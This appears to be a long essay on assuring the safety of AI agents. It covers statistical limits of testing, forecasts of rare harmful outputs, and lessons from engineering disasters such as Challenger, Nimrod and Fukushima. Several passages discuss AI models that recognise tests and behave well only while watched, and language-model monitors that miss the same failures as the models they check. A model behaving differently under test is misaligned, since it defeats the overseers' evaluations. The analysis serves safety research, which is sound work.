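Engineers can enforce the limits of a system's safe range instead of predicting them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this with separate, well-tested guards. Such guards are practical for an agent that needs no outside connection, but harder to build for one that customers buy to browse the web, send messages and spend money. The guard must then allow some of those actions and block others, so its designers need some list of harmful actions.

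## What a clean test record can prove

Unlike a hazard list, tests of the whole system can reveal failures that nobody predicted. If testers see no failures in many tests, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the system fails. This limit includes unforeseen failures, provided the testers would have recognised them.

### The rule of three

Suppose the coding agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance that the agent gets through one task without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how high p could be before a clean record became very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5%, so they solve

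(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an agent's failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure is about 3 in 10,000. If customers use the agent a million times a day, it could fail about 300 times a day and still be consistent with the test record.

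The rule of three is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that did not appear in trials, although it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. 3/n is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

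Some statisticians would rather estimate the failure rate directly, by combining the clean record with other knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this because using a deliberately cautious limit in later calculations can lead to bad decisions. The advice is sound for a failure like deleting the wrong file, where experience with earlier agents is relevant. It helps less with a failure that nobody has imagined, because there is no record of how often it happened before.

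A clean record is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this for a set of 520 test prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench benchmark. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or only 0.5%. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it should make the developer considerably more confident in that rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

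Skilled red-teaming can be much more efficient than testing with ordinary prompts. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with the safe model. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts, none producing the harm, to get equally strong evidence that it occurs once in 2,000 answers rather than once in 1,000. The red team's success rates here are illustrative, and a developer could measure the real ones only by trying the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A team that breaks nearly every model provides little evidence either way.

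### When the assumptions fail

The limit of 300 failures a day depends on several assumptions, and breaking one of them can change the limit more than running thousands of extra tests. The table shows roughly how many failures a day would still be consistent with 10,000 clean tests if the agent is used a million times a day.

| How the tests were done | Upper limit on failures a day |
|---|---|
| Tests are independent and resemble real use, and reviewers notice every failure | 300 |
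| Reviewers notice only one failure in ten | 3,000 |
| Tests consist of 100 tasks, each in 100 versions that pass or fail together | 30,000 |
| Tests leave out a kind of task that makes up 5% of real use | 50,000 |
| The agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them | No useful limit |

If reviewers notice only a share s of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). That share may be close to zero for a kind of harm they have never considered, such as a bad shortcut spreading through notes in shared code. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to the agent, whose longest test lasted eight hours, although customers plan to run it for weeks.

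Developers can easily generate many wordings of one task, so AI tests often include versions that an agent will pass or fail together. If 100 versions of a task all depend on the same skill, the developer has really run only one test. Leaving 5% of real use out of the tests is worse, because the agent could fail on all of it and the tests would not show it.

Some AI models recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only in tests could produce a perfect record of any length, so running more of the same tests would not expose it. If the developer retrains the model, the old record applies only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

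### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Even if every assumption holds, testing soon becomes impractical for the most demanding safety targets. A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

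*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

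Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior information about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first need a billion clean hours. Testers who can run it for only 1,000 hours, but want to show that it has an even chance of lasting a million, must essentially believe that before they start testing.

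Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's past success is weak evidence for that belief when the record is short. If a developer's methods have succeeded in all n attempts, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models would justify about 92% confidence that the eleventh will be safe. Even this assumes that the new model is like the old ones, which is doubtful when the developer has set out to make it more capable.

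Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. Most statistical models of fault-fixing leave out this possibility, but AI developers must account for it because retraining an AI model to stop one bad behaviour may change others.

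Another approach is to combine several systems and rely on them not to fail together. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. An AI developer who uses one language model to monitor another faces a similar problem, because both models may have learned from much the same text and miss the same things.

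Joint failures are hard to rule out by testing because they can be too rare to observe. In an example from Butler and Finelli, the programs fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Testers would still probably see no joint failure in a century of testing.

Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Years of use revealed this reliability, which testing before installation could not have shown. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality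 of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers, who can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and many important failures would show up within a short conversation. But extra copies do not shorten a test of what one agent does over six months, or reveal how agents from thousands of companies will affect each other. It would be even harder to show by testing that a system stays below a one in ten million annual chance of killing 1,000 people, the figure Buhl and colleagues used in their example of an unacceptable risk. By the rule of three, that would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

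### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test that records only whether each answer was acceptable loses some information. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 is different from one that always refuses, but both will usually pass a single test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

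One group of researchers estimates the probability that each test prompt will produce a specified bad behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's word probabilities. The highest probability usually rises as more prompts are tested, and the researchers found that it rises in a fairly regular way. They convert each probability p to −log(−log p) and plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of how many prompts it takes, on average, to find one with a value at least that high. The points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to the number of prompts they expect in real use.

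The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was still about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is only a rough substitute for the chance of getting useful instructions.

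Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also found that testing a model once per request can miss a lot of harmful behavior. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers sampled one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000.

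Sampling 10,000 answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a hundredth of an answer in the estimate. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

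*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of work to severe overuse of computing resources, which the researchers triggered in 12 models. According to the paper, OpenAI's method of simulating real use before release also becomes imprecise when behaviours are rare enough.

All these methods narrow the gap between small tests and large-scale use, but someone must first choose which behaviour to measure, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts resemble those in later use, although attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while companies may handle billions of requests a day.

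### Estimating how many failures will be of a new kind

A developer with a long record of failures can estimate how often the next one will be of a kind it has not seen before. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

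Suppose the coding agent's developer has recorded 2,000 failures and sorted them into types, 12 of which have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/2,000, or 0.6%, because if each of the 2,000 failures in turn had been the last to arrive, 12 of them would have been of a type the developer had not yet seen. If the agent fails 300 times a day, the developer should expect about two of those failures to fit none of the existing types.

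Software testers use the same idea before they have found any failures. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each path that an input takes through a program as a species, and used a tool to run an image-processing program on randomly altered inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million. The program had not crashed, and any crash would have to be on a new path, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this as a way to assess the risk that remains when testing has found no errors.

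Böhme's limits cover only inputs that the testing tool can generate. With language models, the estimate also depends on how people group the answers, because almost every long answer is new. If the developer puts all faulty code in one group, few groups will contain only one answer, and the estimate will be low. Dividing the faulty code into a hundred groups will probably raise the estimate, even though the agent has not changed.

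The estimate can also be imprecise. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) limits the error for any mixture of types. With 2,000 independent observations, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Typical errors are much smaller, but lowering that limit to half a point would take about a million observations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to include situations that a machine learning system has encountered only a few times, as well as those it has never encountered. This is useful because one successful test is weak evidence that the system can handle a situation.

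More seriously, the Good–Turing estimate measures how often new types will appear, not how much harm they will do. The 0.6% may consist entirely of oddly formatted comments, or it may include an agent that erases a hospital's records. The calculation uses only counts, so it gives the same result in both cases. Past failures may suggest how bad new ones tend to be, but the worst are usually too rare to have appeared in the record.

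### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

If testing cannot rule out a rare disaster, experts may calculate its probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the experts' argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

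P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The total risk of disaster is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the same product for an unsound argument. Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

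Ord and colleagues apply this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the physicists' upper bound on the risk.

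In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, and that the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true.

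Physicists strengthened the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider by using several arguments. They expected any microscopic black holes to evaporate. If that was wrong, black holes from cosmic rays should have been trapped inside dense stars, and any that could quickly consume the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago. A mistake in the first argument would not necessarily affect the second, so together they are less likely to fail. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which one of the physicists mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall probability.

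If the argument behind an estimate of an ordinary risk is unsound, the estimate could as easily be too high as too low, but an estimate close to zero has far more room to be too low. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid harmless actions such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They accept that their own argument may be flawed, but calculate that even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, a reader who started from the report's estimate of one in a billion should still raise it about a hundredfold.

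P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the collider. If readers in the earlier example had chosen one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the total would barely have differed from the report's figure. The formula therefore cannot show by itself that an activity is dangerous, but it can show how much a decision depends on a number that nobody has justified.

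Tests of the whole system can help with this problem when failures are frequent enough to observe. The rule of three puts an upper limit on P(X) directly, whether or not the safety argument is sound, because a failure counts whatever its cause. The coding agent's safety case aims for fewer than one serious loss per million tasks, so the developer would need about 3 million realistic tasks without a serious loss to support that figure without relying on its hazard list. Such tests are expensive but feasible for short tasks. For a disaster that might happen once in a century, the developer still has to rely on an argument.

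### Can the unimagined have a probability?

A safety argument can be unsound because it contains an arithmetical error or because it omits something nobody knows about. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The estimate was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which provides additional heat. Kelvin could have doubted his result, but he could not have assigned a probability to radioactive heating without first thinking of it.

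Philosophers deal with such cases by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the possibilities on the list". The developer might assign a 90% probability to the next serious incident coming from a listed failure mode and 10% to it coming from anything else. This avoids giving unlisted failures a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against using zero for anything logically possible, because under the usual rules of probability no later evidence can raise it.

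The catch-all has a serious weakness, which the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed in 1970. Learning from evidence requires knowing how likely that evidence would be under each hypothesis. The developer can estimate how likely 5,000 clean tests would be if the agent sometimes deleted files, but "something else is wrong" does not predict any particular result. People can avoid this problem by comparing only the hypotheses on the list, but then they cannot find out how likely it is that the whole list is wrong, and a safety assurance depends on that probability.

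The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people can learn from experience that they tend to overlook things. If four of a company's last 20 serious incidents were of kinds missing from its hazard lists, it would be foolish to leave only 0.1% of the probability for the catch-all category in its next list. Their reasoning is sensible and similar to the Good–Turing estimate, but it depends on the next system being like the earlier ones. A company with no serious incidents has nothing to count, and may prefer a decision rule that does not need probabilities.

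In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for how people should revise their beliefs after discovering a new possibility. They can take probability from the old possibilities and give it to the new one, but they must keep the ratios between the old ones the same. Suppose a developer thinks a missing file is 60% likely to be the agent's fault and 40% likely to be the customer's. It then learns that another company's agent could have deleted the file, and gives this a 20% chance. Under the rule, the other probabilities become 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule does not determine the 20%, or how much probability the developer should have reserved for unknown causes before it learned of this one.

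The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the ratios should sometimes change, because a new possibility can change the meaning of existing evidence. Suppose, for example, that a developer begins with even odds on whether its agent is safe or flawed, and believes that a clean test record is 19 times as likely from a safe agent. After a clean record, it is 95% confident that the agent is safe. Someone then points out that a flawed agent might recognise the tests and behave well until release.

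Under reverse Bayesianism, the developer would keep the odds at 19 to 1 and divide the remaining 5% between flaws that the tests could reveal and flaws that the agent would hide. But if the developer now thinks that half of all flawed agents would pass by recognising the tests, a clean record is only about 1.9 times as likely from a safe agent as from a flawed one. The developer's confidence that the agent is safe should then fall to about 66%, even though the agent and the test results have not changed. Steele and Stefánsson's view is more convincing here, so a developer who learns of a new failure mode should add it to the hazard list and also reconsider the old evidence.

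## Assured systems that failed: the record of other fields

Developers often learn of a new failure mode when something goes wrong. Other fields have decades of such lessons, including some from disasters that followed a serious safety assessment. The records often show which hazards the assessors listed, which they missed, and who already knew about the ones they missed.

### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

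During the Second World War, some physicists worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a nuclear fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Others gave persuasive reasons why it could not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The following year, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a detailed calculation. For the reaction to spread, nitrogen nuclei in each newly heated region would have to release energy faster than the region lost it as radiation. Where the three physicists lacked measurements, they assumed the worst case. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed a very high rate.

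Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of less than three at the highest. The physicists admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support, and that the air might conceivably burn in some less simple way. The conclusion has held up. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Even if the oceans had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

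The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954 produced 15 megatons, although the bomb's designers had expected five or six, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The usual explanation is that they overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of particle colliders, repeats this explanation and notes that Ord and colleagues used the test as an example of an incomplete model.

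The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong, though people repeated it for decades, even at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7, and that colleagues at a second weapons laboratory got similar results. Scientists in 1954 did greatly underestimate how much tritium lithium-7 produces, but this doesn't explain the yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations and doubt that anyone will ever fully understand what went wrong.

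The size of the explosion was not a complete surprise either. In *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Department, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found a message sent 11 days before the test in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons. The organisers' policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and property against the most likely one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had planned for an even larger explosion, and this planning may have saved lives.

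The worst harm came from radioactive fallout, which reached inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission blamed an unexpected shift in the wind, but Kunkle and Ristvet show that the error in the wind forecast was within the normal range. They also argue that the fallout would have reached the atolls even at the expected yield, because the cloud would still have been enormous. The organisers knew that fallout was dangerous and required that the predicted danger zone include no inhabited islands, but they were wrong about where the fallout would land.

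The 1946 study had an easier task than the Bravo designers because it only had to show that one quantity stayed below another, and it could make every doubtful assumption in the safe direction. The designers needed an accurate figure for a new device. Their upper limit on the yield proved much better than their best estimate, which is a good reason to prefer pessimistic limits in safety work. But that limit covered only the yield, so it did not protect the islanders from a mistake about fallout.

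### Challenger

NASA had already listed the failure that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven on January 28, 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of a joint apart instead of together, which loosened the seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a NASA engineer that year called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." A 1978 memo warned that a poor seal could lead to catastrophic failure.

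From December 1982, NASA's list of critical items recorded that a leak at a joint in the space shuttle's boosters could destroy the vehicle and crew, and that the second O-ring might not work if the first failed. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983. Hot gas damaged O-rings on several later flights, and managers increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, describes how managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol rejected calls for a delay. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch, compared with 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous flight.

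*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman, reports that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights of all kinds, 121 had failed. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 flights.

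Feynman also criticised how managers used past flights as evidence. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through, and managers described this as a safety factor of three because the ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. A new bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under normal load, even if the bridge is still standing.

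Feynman made a rare attempt to estimate the chance of an unforeseen failure in the shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half, so it seemed reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. That was enough running time for 500 missions of one engine, which gave a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting problems NASA already knew about. The estimate is crude and depends on a long record of failures, but management's figure for all causes together was 200 times lower.

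### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the year before a fire destroyed the aircraft. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but the review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE's staff had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included hazard H73, which covered the fire that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London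 Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible because the dangerous arrangement of pipes was visible to anyone who inspected the aircraft for fire risks. The hazard was already on the list, but nobody had properly assessed it, so a longer list would not have helped. The 30 years of flying were evidence of safety, but they could not show that an ageing fuel system would stay as safe as it had been.

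### Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan planned for tsunami waves of about 3 metres, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to nearly 6 metres. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent waves of about 14 metres over the site. The water flooded most of the emergency generators, cooling failed, and three reactor cores melted.

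Some people had expected larger waves. In 2002, a Japanese government panel said a major tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008, TEPCO's own staff used this finding to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers doubted the assumption behind the figure and asked a civil engineering society to study it further. In 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a government safety committee about evidence that a huge tsunami had struck the region in the year 869. By 2011, TEPCO had still not built new defences.

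A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made and that people could and should have foreseen it. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it did not think they could have foreseen such a tsunami. Both views have some support. Most seismologists had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there, but the plant needed protection against high water from any cause, even if no one could predict that particular earthquake.

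### Which kind of miss is most common?

Assessors can miss a danger because nobody imagined it, because they imagined it and judged it negligible, or because someone who knew about it was not heard. Real cases often involve more than one of these.

| Failure | Main kind of miss |
|---|---|
| Castle Bravo's yield | Designers calculated it as an upper limit but did not expect it |
| Castle Bravo's fallout | Organisers knew the hazard but wrongly judged that it would not reach inhabited islands |
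| Challenger | Engineers warned managers, who did not act |
| Nimrod | Assessors listed the hazard, assumed the aircraft was safe and never finished the work |
| Fukushima | Specialists warned of higher waves, and managers doubted them |

No case in the table is mainly a failure of imagination, although the unknown flaw in the Bravo calculation may have been one. People had usually thought of the danger, then dismissed it or ignored those who took it seriously. Dismissing a danger and ignoring a warning are hard to separate, because managers who ignore a warning have often judged the danger negligible. Managers at Fukushima, for example, had a tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres and a reason to doubt it.

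Some technologies cause harms that nobody imagined beforehand. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the gases did not burn and were much less poisonous than the alternatives. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The original safety tests could not have revealed this because they covered only effects on people and buildings nearby. Harm of this kind may build up for decades without an accident to investigate, so a collection of famous accidents will tend to leave it out.

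### Counting failures among approved drugs

To learn how often careful assessments miss something, researchers need to follow every product that passed, including those that caused no trouble, rather than study only famous accidents. Nicholas Downing and colleagues did this in 2017 for the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010.

Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one new safety event. These drugs had 123 events in total: 61 new boxed warnings, which are the agency's most serious kind, 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. The first event typically occurred around four years after approval. Events were more common for drugs the agency had approved through its accelerated route, which can rely on indirect evidence of benefit.

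Some of these warnings concerned side effects that regulators already suspected, and others described a known risk more precisely, so it does not follow that a third of new drugs had an unknown unknown. The psoriasis drug Raptiva is a borderline example. Its maker withdrew it in 2009 after several patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Doctors already knew that suppressing the immune system could lead to infections, but the drug's original label did not mention this one. The patients had taken Raptiva for more than three years, much longer than the main trials lasted.

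Tests can miss rare failures, which explains part of the pattern. In a separate study of drugs approved from 2005 to 2012, Downing and colleagues found that the main trials for a typical approved use enrolled 760 patients. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect up to about 1 patient in 250.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

To predict how often a reactor core will suffer severe damage, nuclear engineers combine the probabilities of many possible chains of events. In 1975, a US government study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The predicted rate implied less than one core melt in that time, but there had been five, with one at Three Mile Island in the United States, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union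 and three at Fukushima in Japan.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima and the US study did not cover reactors like Chernobyl's. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there were three accidents in total, and the chance of at least that many at the predicted rate is about 4%. The United States alone had one core melt in about 3,700 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one in that time is about 17%, so the US record does not refute the prediction.

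The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the worldwide accident record rules out the nuclear industry's estimates of accident frequency with high confidence, even after allowing for differences in safety between countries and periods. The argument is strongest against the very low figures that manufacturers quote for newer designs, if those figures are meant to cover the whole range of real operation. It is weaker evidence about the safety of a particular modern plant, because operators changed their equipment and training after each accident. Reactors ran for over 5,000 reactor-years after Fukushima without another core melt, but by the rule of three, that only puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year on the rate.

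The danger at Three Mile Island was also known before the accident. When a relief valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had built both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a reactor's core, and asked them to send operators new instructions. The company had not sent the instructions by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake.

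The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance distinguishes completeness uncertainty, which concerns what a risk model leaves out, from parameter and model uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails, and model uncertainty concerns whether its equations and assumptions are right. Analysts can address some omissions, such as fires they chose not to model, through further analysis or by estimating an upper limit on the risk. They cannot do this for a failure mode that nobody has identified, so regulators also consider safety margins and independent layers of protection. This is more honest than widening the range around the final risk estimate and implying that it covers unidentified failures.

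### Limits of the accident record

People choose cases like Challenger because they ended badly, so these cases cannot show what share of safety assessments fail. They also make warnings look more reliable than they are, because an inquiry concentrates on the warning that came true. An organisation may receive hundreds of warnings a year, most of them about things that never happen. The O-rings were one of many items on NASA's critical list, and the official who signed the O-ring waiver told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the boosters had seemed among the least worrisome parts of the programme.

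Hindsight also affects how investigators classify missed failures. An investigator who knows that a joint leaked can search ten years of memos for leaking joints and will probably find some, but those memos would have stood out much less among all the others before the failure. This makes "known to someone who was not heard" look more common than it would to someone who didn't know the outcome. Challenger still belongs in that category, because engineers objected the night before the launch and gave the right reason.

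The balance between unimagined failures and dismissed warnings may be different in AI. Reactor designs change slowly, engineers understand the physics of heat and radiation, and operators have thousands of reactor-years of experience. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, and biologists can often explain its side effects. AI companies may replace a model within months, and they have no comparable theory that predicts what the next one will do. A larger share of AI failures may therefore be ones that nobody imagined. But AI companies also face the pressures that led managers at NASA and TEPCO to dismiss warnings, such as schedules, costs and a run of earlier successes.

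### How aviation learned from surprises

Commercial aviation supports a more hopeful view. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft makers achieved this by building aircraft, investigating crashes and changing the designs, rather than by foreseeing every failure.

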